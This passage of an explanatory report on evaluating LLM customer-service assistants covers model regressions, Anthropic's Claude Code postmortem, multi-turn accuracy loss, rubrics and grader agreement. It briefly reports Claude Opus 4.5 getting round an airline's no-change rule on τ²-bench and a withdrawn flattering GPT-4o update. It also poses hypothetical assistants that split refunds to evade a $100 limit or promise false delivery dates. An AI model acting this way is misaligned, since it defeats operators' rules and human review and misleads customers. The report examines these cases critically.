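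*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which is closer to the shop's situation, tested whether four models followed a bank's conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The evidence that harness effects differ between models was suggestive, not conclusive (p = 0.07), but a team that tested only one harness could easily have picked the wrong model for a different harness.

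### A new model can break old prompts

Developers usually adjust a system prompt until the current model does what they want, so they may never write down what it already does without being told to. Suppose the shop's model always ends a refusal with the support team's phone number. Nobody adds an instruction for this to the system prompt, and the next model leaves the number out.

*What Prompts Don't Say* measured how behaviour changed across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 from 2024. In most cases the behaviour stayed stable or improved after an update, but in 22.9% it got worse. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. One minor GPT-4o update made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support information and 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

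A higher average score can hide requests that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old model handles 900 of 1,000 test requests correctly. The new one fixes 60 of the 100 failures but breaks 45 requests that used to work, so the success rate rises from 90% to 91.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found such failures in practice, and no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, could predict which cases would break.

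Replacing one generation of models with another can cause large losses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The regression rate was 22.6% for the move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, while it was 6.7% for the smaller step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with a simple prompt. A prompt with a detailed rubric produced more regressions in nearly every model family.

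Developers can't always keep the old model, because suppliers retire models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects handled this. Some applications stopped working outright. Others sent a setting that the new model rejected, so changing the model's name in the code was not enough. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the failure was silent because the code caught the error and returned something that looked normal. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

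Stored tests make it easier to move an application to a new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio runs its tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until everything passes. Tursio then runs more tests to check that existing work still succeeds. Its first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut that to a couple of weeks.

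### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The API through which other developers use Anthropic's models was unaffected, so testing the models there would not have revealed any of the three problems.

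On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting affects how long the model works on a problem before acting. On high, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results on medium but much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Its tests had detected the drop in quality, but it had misjudged how much of a drop users would accept in exchange for speed.

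The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can read why it made each edit. It also uses a cache, which makes requests cheaper by reusing text that the servers have recently processed. After a session is idle for an hour, the cached text is gone, so the next request costs more. The engineers meant to cut that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned.

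Instead, the code deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. With less and less record of why it had chosen its course, the model forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

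The third change came on 16 April, with the release of Claude Opus 4.7. This model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

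The caching bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Many staff were also using a version meant for testing new features rather than the public one. Finding the cause took more than a week.

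User reports were also hard to interpret. Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A test can easily miss a 3% drop. Liu and Han calculate that comparing single runs on 445 coding tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more.

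Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the public version, and release riskier changes gradually. The company is reporting findings about its own product, and it gives no figures for how much the first two changes reduced quality.

### When the fault lies in the servers

An earlier report, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* from September 2025, describes a different kind of failure, in which three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses in August and early September. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes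 made the software discard the most probable token when choosing the next one.

These bugs did reach the API, so a shop that had built its assistant on Claude could have seen its answers get worse without changing its prompt, documents or code. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could inspect. In both 2025 and 2026, user reports helped Anthropic find faults that its tests had missed.

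### The dispute over chatbots' voting answers

Testing a chatbot's model through a developer interface can give different results from testing the product the public uses. This became an issue before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of seven chatbots, using questions taken from Google's autocomplete. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. She said 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

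McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the NPR story, reports Anthropic's objection that the testers did part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

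Anthropic's objection is plausible. Its consumer chatbot has its own default instructions, which the company had recently updated to improve responses to requests for voting advice. The News International (2026) reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* that the company had also announced, in mid-October, a plan to include voting details from the nonprofit Democracy Works. People who had tested models' election answers in 2024 also noted in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites.

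Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been missing, which doesn't show that they would have corrected the errors. If the testers' comparison of the two interfaces was sound, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's error rate. But the comparison was internal, and its value depends on how many questions it covered and whether it came before or after Anthropic's October changes. Putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same days, and publishing every answer, would settle most of the dispute. For now, the one-in-three figure is stronger evidence about Claude as the testers ran it than about what voters saw on Anthropic's website.

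## What does it mean for an output to serve the user's intent?

An answer that gives the wrong voting deadline fails a voter under any definition. Many requests to the kitchen shop's assistant are harder to judge. Suppose a customer whose kettle has stopped heating writes, "My kettle came 36 days ago. Can I still return it?" The 30 days for returning unwanted goods are over, so "no" is a correct answer to the question she typed. But the rule on faulty goods still covers her kettle, so she is entitled to the refund she wants.

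User intent is what the user is trying to achieve, and the request may state only part of it. An assistant can aim at the literal request, the goal behind it, the user's satisfaction at the time, or the user's longer-term interest. These aims often, but not always, call for the same reply.

### Where the targets come apart

In the kettle question, the literal request differs from the goal, and the goal matters more. But an assistant can guess the goal wrong. If a customer writes "cancel order 5120" and the assistant ships the newer model instead because it decides she would prefer it, she may receive something she never wanted. Following the literal request is safer when the assistant has little evidence about the goal and the action is hard to undo.

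An output can satisfy a user without serving her goal. Suppose a customer needs a new pan for a dinner on Saturday, but the warehouse can't deliver it until the following Tuesday. An assistant that promises delivery on Friday will probably get a better rating at the end of the chat than one that gives the real date. The customer discovers on Saturday that she has no pan, after the shop has recorded her rating.

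Another customer is buying her third non-stick pan in two years because her metal whisk keeps scratching the coating. If the assistant just sells her the pan, she gets what she asked for and leaves happy, but a sentence about the whisk might save her from buying a fourth. Some product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed face this conflict in education, where they must balance how engaging a personalised maths story is against how well it teaches. Users' approval can mislead developers too, as OpenAI found with a flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

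The customer's longer-term interest is the hardest of the four to act on, because the assistant has little information about her life and she has not asked it for general advice about her kitchen. The shop could reasonably have the assistant mention the whisk once and then sell her the pan.

The shop's policy can conflict with all four targets. If a kettle fails after 13 months, the customer asks for a refund, wants one, would be pleased to get one and would be better off with it. But the policy doesn't allow one, so the developers will count a polite refusal as a success. It therefore helps to grade compliance with the policy separately from how well the assistant served the customer within it. Anthropic's guide describes a similar separation at Descript, which built the evaluations for its video-editing agent around not breaking things, doing what the user asked, and doing it well.

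### A loophole in an airline's policy

A policy also has a literal text and a purpose. In one τ²-bench task, a simulated customer wanted to change a flight booking. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer, but failed the test as written.

*Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes Anthropic's fuller account. The policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. Opus 4.5 found two ways around this rule instead of refusing. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, which it reasoned was not a modification. The other was to upgrade the customer to a cabin that allowed changes and then change the flight. Anthropic wrote that empathy for customers in difficulty appeared to drive the behaviour. The commentary raises the question of to whom such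 a model is "aligned".

Anthropic's claim is about the user, and whether the model also served the airline depends on the details. Suppose the higher cabin costs $60 more. A customer who pays the $60, changes her flight and stays in that cabin has bought flexibility at the airline's price, and the airline may welcome the sale. If she then moves back to basic economy and gets the $60 back, she has received for free the flexibility that other passengers pay for. Airlines can sell basic economy cheaply partly because it is inflexible, so this defeats the purpose of the rule. The airline in τ²-bench is fictional, so it has no accounts that could show whether it gained or lost.

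For a clearer case, suppose a customer returns a faulty $150 mixer to the kitchen shop and the assistant issues two refunds of $75. Each payment is within the assistant's $100 limit and the customer is delighted, but most managers would call this a breach, because the limit exists so that a person reviews large refunds.

A pass-or-fail score counts both the airline case and a booking for the wrong date as failures. Developers who read the trace can see the difference and decide what to change. If they want the assistant to follow the purpose of a rule, they can state that purpose in the system prompt. If they accept the loophole, they would need to correct the task's success criteria.

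### What prompts and requests leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several inconsistent behaviours would all be valid. Its example is a travel assistant whose prompt doesn't specify whether to remind users about visas. One model might include the reminder and another might not, and both would have followed the prompt.

One study collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. Scripts and LLM judges then checked the outputs against all 20. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out.

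Results varied widely around that average. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were this reliable for 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply only in certain situations, like the shop's rule on faulty goods. The main experiment used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer models may meet more unstated requirements.

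Writing everything down has its own cost. When prompts stated one requirement at a time, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When prompts stated 19 together, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average. If misses were independent, the chance that a reply met all 19 would be:

0.987¹⁹ ≈ 0.78

0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05

Some replies probably miss several requirements at once, so the second figure is likely too low. Even so, a modest drop in how often each requirement is met can mean that few replies meet them all. An automatic search for the requirements worth stating did better than listing every one. On Llama 3.3, it raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, largely by leaving out requirements the model already met by default.

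Test cases can be underspecified too. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked one particular location. An agent could therefore fail even if its script was correct. The guide recommends writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, though experts don't always agree on what a good answer is.

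### When a request arrives in pieces

Users often supply missing details later in the conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well models cope with this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces. For example, one maths problem became a question about how long it would take to make some snowballs, followed by the number made per hour, the target number and the rate of melting. A language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per turn.

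Fifteen models did worse on all six kinds of task when they received instructions one piece at a time instead of all at once, with an average relative drop of 39%. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time from complete instructions and 46.0% of the time from pieces. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since the models reached 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list.

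Over ten repeats of each conversation, the models' good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) became only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too early, and then stick to it even when later messages contradicted it.

The models in that study are now old, but researchers have since repeated it with newer ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a 33% drop for these models, though some lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

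Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of the same kinds of task and added something real customers do, which is to raise an idea and then drop it. They tested eight models, from small older ones to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5:

| How the user gives the task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces | 55.4% |
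| In pieces, with two extra clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Over all 414 tasks, Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from about 95% to 61% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 93% to 63%, so the small models did not cause the main drop. Luna's accuracy fell only slightly on code (96% to 93%) but by more than half on database queries (94% to 43%).

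The last row of the table matters for customer service. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, wonders about swapping the kettle for a blue one, and then says she would rather have the money. She still wants the refund, but the assistant might send a blue kettle. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that models had solved when no change was raised but failed when a change was raised and then rejected. The rejected idea appeared in 60% of the wrong answers.

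*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found much smaller losses when a user revealed details gradually. GPT-5.5 lost 3 points on maths, 4 on database queries, 6 on coding and 19 on web research. Switching to a related task hurt maths more, lowering accuracy from 99.0% to 87.5% after two switches. The simulated user revealed details only twice and introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have made them harder to miss. The effect's size evidently depends a good deal on how the simulated user talks, so a shop can't apply either study's percentages directly to its own customers.

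### Is the model or the conversation at fault?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute Laban's explanation. They argue that models remain capable but misread users by interpreting vague messages as an average user would have meant them. They also point out that the simulated users never object to a wrong assumption, whereas a real customer might write "no, I said the kettle". In their test, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from above 90% to 48.5% when instructions came in pieces. It rose to 72.6% when another model, guided by lessons from earlier failures, rewrote the conversation as one complete request.

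This result supports their view that models can do the task once someone has put the request together. It fits less well with their further claim that the necessary information is missing, so larger models and better training can't solve the problem, since the user has stated every requirement by the last turn of these conversations. And in *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised a small Llama model's accuracy on split-up tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

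The two explanations suggest much the same remedy for someone building an application. The harness can keep a current statement of what the customer wants (for example, a refund for order 4417, not an exchange) and give it to the model at each turn. When Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a perfect statement of this kind, its accuracy on database queries after a task switch rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. A real harness would have to write the statement itself and would sometimes get it wrong.

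### When to ask a question

The assistant could have asked the customer whether her kettle still worked. Whether asking is a good idea depends on how often the answer would change the outcome and how many customers would leave because of the question.

Suppose 100 customers ask whether they can return a kettle after 36 days, and 30 of the kettles are faulty. An immediate "no" fails those 30 customers. If the assistant first asks whether the kettle is faulty, and 10 of the 100 leave without replying, at most 10 go unserved. But if only five kettles were faulty, asking would raise the number of unserved customers from five to as many as 10. When both kinds of failure count equally, asking is worthwhile if the share of customers with an unstated detail that changes the answer is larger than the share who would give up. The shop might well consider it worse for a customer to miss out on a $45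 refund than to abandon a chat, and that would favour asking.

It is often simpler to give the rules for both unwanted and faulty goods in the same reply. This works when there are few possibilities and the assistant is only giving information. Before it issues a refund or cancels an order, it has to establish which case applies.

Models often answer when they should wait. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) found that most of the models it tested scored only about 0.2 to 0.4 on a measure of holding back. Liu and colleagues consider early guesses a reasonable result of training that rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. They add that users typically expect a provisional answer straight away and that repeated questions frustrate this expectation.

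Questions also lengthen the conversation. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, two clarifications that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. However, the user volunteered those clarifications, and the model did not need them. A question that brings out a missing fact could easily help more than the added length hurts. Agents don't reliably choose such questions, though, as their results on PersonaCUABench showed. A team can test whether its agent does by including some tasks that should start with a question and others in which asking would only waste the customer's time.

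### Measuring the quality that matters

Once a team has decided what serving the customer means, it needs a way to measure it. How well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure is called its construct validity. A consistent measurement can still have low construct validity. For example, a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and be a poor measure of fitness.

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who test whether applications demean or stereotype social groups. One had examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of the examples contained words about gender but had nothing to do with gender bias. Every participant had at some point decided against using a published measurement tool because of concerns about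 its usefulness, and validity was one of their main considerations.

Some qualities are hard to measure. Van der Maden and colleagues describe how the team behind Google's NotebookLM tried to judge whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining. Yes-or-no ratings and numerical scales were inadequate, partly because humour depends heavily on context.

Customer service assistants are often graded on groundedness, the extent to which the retrieved passages support a reply, instead of on whether the reply serves the customer's intent. Groundedness is convenient because a grader can judge it from the trace alone, without finding out what the customer was trying to do. But if the search returns only the 30-day rule, a reply telling the customer with the broken kettle that she can't return it is fully grounded. If the developers then tune the system prompt to raise groundedness, the assistant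 may keep more closely to the retrieved passages and become less likely to ask about a fault.

The shop can check the measure against the judgement of experienced staff. Suppose staff review 100 conversations and conclude that the assistant served the customer in 80 of them. The groundedness check passes 95 conversations, 78 of which are among those 80. The chance that a conversation served the customer, given that it passed, is:

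78 / 95 ≈ 82%

Before running the check, the shop would have put the chance that a customer got what she needed at 80%. A pass is almost no further evidence that she did, because the check also passed 17 of the 20 conversations in which the assistant failed the customer.

The check is still useful for catching invented policies. For research agents, Anthropic's guide combines groundedness with checks that the answer covers key facts and that its sources are authoritative. A coverage check that required any reply about a late return to mention faulty goods would have caught the kettle mistake, but someone at the shop would first have had to realise that customers who ask about returns sometimes have a broken kettle.

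## How can an output be judged when there is no single correct answer?

The customer with the broken kettle should get $45 back and a message explaining the refund. Only one amount is correct, but many messages would be acceptable, and two good ones may share few words.

### Comparing a reply with a reference

For many years, researchers graded generated text mainly by comparing it with a reference, an answer that a person had written beforehand. The best-known metrics of this kind are BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, which followed in 2004 for summaries. In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output. BLEU instead uses the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, along with the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares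 and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the shop's reference is "Your kettle is covered for a year, so we have refunded $45 to your card." Two other replies score as follows:

| Reply | ROUGE (single words) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry it stopped heating. Faulty items qualify for twelve months, and $45 is on its way back." | 20% | 0 |
| "Your kettle is not covered, so we have not refunded $45 to your card." | 80% | 0.42 |

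The apology is as good a reply as the reference, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. The refusal states the wrong decision, but it differs from the reference mainly by the word "not", which lowers its score only slightly.

BLEU was designed to be averaged over a whole test set, and it can compare each sentence with several reference translations. It suits translation better than customer service because the original sentence limits what a good translation can contain. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) states that language models used as judges tend to match human preferences more closely than word-overlap metrics do, although the judges' scores vary from run to run. Exact comparison still works when an answer has only one correct form, such as an order number.

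### Checking outcomes and facts

Code that checks the payment records doesn't depend on how a reply is worded, but it works only if its author has thought of every acceptable outcome. If the shop also lets customers choose a new kettle, a check that looks only for a $45 refund will wrongly fail trials that end in a replacement. Payment records also don't show whether the customer understood what happened.

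For the message itself, developers can list the facts that a reply must contain, such as the amount and the reason for the refund. They also need to list what it must not contain, since a reply could include every required fact and still wrongly promise the money by tomorrow. They can combine both lists in a rubric, with points for each item.

Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026), in *HelpBench*, used such rubrics to grade advice on digital privacy, safety and security. They took 450 questions from Reddit posts and reworded them. Many of the questions have several valid answers, so each one got its own rubric. One expert drafted the factual criteria and another checked them, often after further research. One question concerns Tor, a network that hides what people do online, and its "bridges", which are unlisted entry points. The user asks how a bridge can hide the use of Tor if governments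 can look up bridges too. The factual part of the rubric comes to 21 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains that getting a full list of bridges is slow or difficult | 5 |
| Explains that added software disguises Tor traffic | 5 |
| Confirms that governments can find and block bridges | 3 |
| Does not claim that governments can easily block all bridges | 3 |
| Does not claim that bridges fail to hide the use of Tor | 5 |

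An answer might explain the disguise and confirm that governments can block bridges, but then claim they can easily block them all. It would earn 5 + 3 + 5 = 13 points, or 62%. An empty answer would earn 8 points, or 38%, for avoiding the two false claims. (The full rubric adds points for qualities such as relevance and tone.) A reader who sees only the 38% could easily think the empty answer was partly useful.

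The 18 models tested scored 82% on average, but one response in ten scored below 65%, and some of the advice was harmful. Adding up points assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. That is reasonable for tone and brevity but less so for a refund sent to the wrong customer, so the shop might fail any reply that breaks a critical rule, regardless of its other points.

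Meiklejohn and colleagues also had an expert score one response to each question and a second expert review the scores. The two resolved every disagreement by discussion, so the final scores can't show how often they would have differed working alone. When a language model applied the same rubrics, its scores correlated closely with the experts' on factual criteria (0.96) but less closely on more subjective criteria such as tone (0.78).

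Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time, but it seems to help. In *RubricRAG* (2026), LLM judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they used rubrics people had written for the specific question than when they used general rubrics or none.

### Choosing between two replies

A team that can't write down what makes a reply good may still be able to recognise the better of two. In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees both replies and picks one. This helps because most replies look fine when rated one at a time. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models rate each reply in a pair separately, and checked whether the one that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score. On a five-point scale, a large Llama 3 model scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave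 both the same score in 42.5%.

A comparison shows only which reply is better, not whether either is good enough. If two versions of the assistant both wrongly refuse the kettle refund, the more polite refusal will probably win.

Preferences may also fail to produce a ranking. Say three members of staff compare a short reply, a warm one and a detailed one:

- Ana prefers short to warm, and warm to detailed.
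- Ben prefers warm to detailed, and detailed to short.
- Chloe prefers detailed to short, and short to warm.

Two of the three people prefer the short reply to the warm one, two prefer the warm reply to the detailed one, and two prefer the detailed reply to the short one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the group has no favourite. Developers who compared only the short and warm replies would not find this out.

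Graders must also be able to recognise a good reply when they read it, before anyone has acted on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away, and again when their later browsing or email suggested they had acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often after they had checked other sources. The sample is tiny and the change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045). But the shop's customer who liked the promise of a pan by Friday would also lose trust in that reply if the pan hadn't arrived by Saturday.

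### Measuring agreement between graders

If a grade depends heavily on who gives it, the score reflects the graders as much as the assistant. The simplest way to check for this is to have two people grade the same replies independently and count how often they agree.

Two members of staff grade 100 of the assistant's replies. Each passes 90 of them, and their verdicts match on 84. This seems respectable, but graders who pass nine replies in ten will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention to the replies. The chance that both pass a given reply is 0.9 × 0.9, and the chance that both fail it is 0.1 × 0.1:

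pₑ = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible. With pₒ for the observed agreement, it is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The counts show what has gone wrong:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
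| **First grader passes** | 82 | 8 |
| **First grader fails** | 8 | 2 |

The two graders each failed ten replies, but only two replies were on both lists. Developers deciding which replies to fix would get mostly different answers depending on the grader.

For comparison, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an LLM judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. Their raw agreement was only about five points higher than that of the shop's staff. But the kappa implies that they would have agreed by chance on about 55% of the items, so they had far more room to disagree than the staff did.

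When failures are rare, a few replies can change kappa greatly. If the shop's two graders had agreed on four failures instead of two, their agreement would have been 88% and their kappa 0.33. The shop can get a steadier kappa by adding more replies it suspects are bad, but the result will then describe that sample rather than the shop's ordinary conversations.

Experts with written criteria disagree too. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who had each decided whether a response met a particular criterion. There were 34 criteria, and usually two physicians judged each case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were passes, chance agreement would be about 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65,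 which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. (This treats all the physicians and criteria as alike, so it is only an approximation.)

Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for just 2.4%.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which a question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty. When the uncertainty was medical, meaning that more detail from the user would not have resolved it, they disagreed on only 13.4% of cases. The shop's staff might similarly disagree about a reply to "Can I still return it?" until someone specifies in the test case whether the kettle works. Adding such details won't remove most disagreements, however,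 because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in the physicians' data.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Some disagreements remain because both graders are right. For example, the assistant politely refuses a refund to the customer whose kettle fails after 13 months, and explains the rule. The reply is helpful if "helpful" means giving her correct information, but not if it means getting her closer to a working kettle. A single grader may see that both judgments are defensible.

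Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one verdict on an output can be reasonable. Most grading tasks require the grader to pick one verdict, a format called forced choice. The paper proposes asking instead for a response set, meaning every verdict the grader considers reasonable.

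Suppose ten people grade the 13-month reply by forced choice, and six choose "helpful" and four "unhelpful". Each grader may think only the verdict they chose is defensible, or all ten may accept both verdicts and six happened to pick "helpful". The forced choices are identical, but "helpful" would appear in 60% of the response sets in the first case and in all of them in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices alone, unless the task tells graders how to choose when they accept both verdicts. Many teams discard even the six-to-four split by recording only the majority label, "helpful".

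This can lead a team to choose the wrong LLM judge. Say the shop wants a judge that flags any reply someone could reasonably call unhelpful, so that staff can review it. It tries two judges on 100 replies, of which 60 are clearly helpful, 10 are clearly unhelpful and 30 could be called either. On those 30, most staff chose "helpful". The lenient judge also calls all 30 helpful, and it misses five of the clearly unhelpful replies. The strict judge calls all 30 unhelpful and gets every clear case right.

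| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the staff's majority labels | 95% | 70% |
| Correct decisions about what to send for review | 65% | 100% |

If the shop relied on the majority labels, it would pick the lenient judge and miss 35 of the 40 replies it wanted to review. If it wanted to flag only clearly unhelpful replies, the lenient judge would be better. Guerdan and colleagues therefore argue that whoever uses the verdicts should decide how to treat ambiguous cases, rather than leave that to each grader's habits.

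The study tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as judges. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the analysis, which used eight models, the judge of toxic comments that ranked first by response sets ranked seventh by forced choice.

The 31% is a worst case and depends partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who picked one verdict would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates based on how language models behaved. When the rate was low, a team could do nearly as well with forced choices if it compared the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, not just the majority label. Nobody yet knows which rates are typical of human graders,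 so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

The easiest remedy is to tell graders what to do when two verdicts seem reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option for those cases. Where this isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, which may take graders more effort. In their simulations, a team that already had forced-choice grades could recover most of the benefit by collecting both forced-choice grades and response sets for 100 items.

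### Criteria that change during grading

The graders described so far knew what they were looking for, but *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often work this out only as they grade. The paper calls this change in people's standards "criteria drift".

The researchers recruited nine practitioners who had built products or company software with language models. Each participant received 100 tweets and a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each tweet. Participants had up to 40 minutes to devise automatic checks for the outputs with a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggested criteria, participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool then selected the checks that best matched their marks. The researchers watched them work and asked them to think aloud.

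Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure whether to accept "Nike" when the model had taken it from the hashtag "#Nike" and dropped the symbol, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

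A change of this kind can be an improvement or a lowering of standards. Someone who adds a rule after noticing an unforeseen problem has learned something about the task, but relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it may only mean that the person has become used to the model's mistakes. The study had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show which happened with the proper nouns.

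Either way, drift makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose the shop's grader passes 50 of the first 60 replies, decides that replies should also say when the money will arrive, and passes 28 of the remaining 40. The total of 78% mixes two standards. When she regrades the first 60 under the new rule, only 42 pass, and the total falls to 70%. If she had graded an old version of the assistant before adding the rule and a new version afterward, she could have mistaken the effect of her stricter standard for a regression in the assistant.

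### Do criteria settle?

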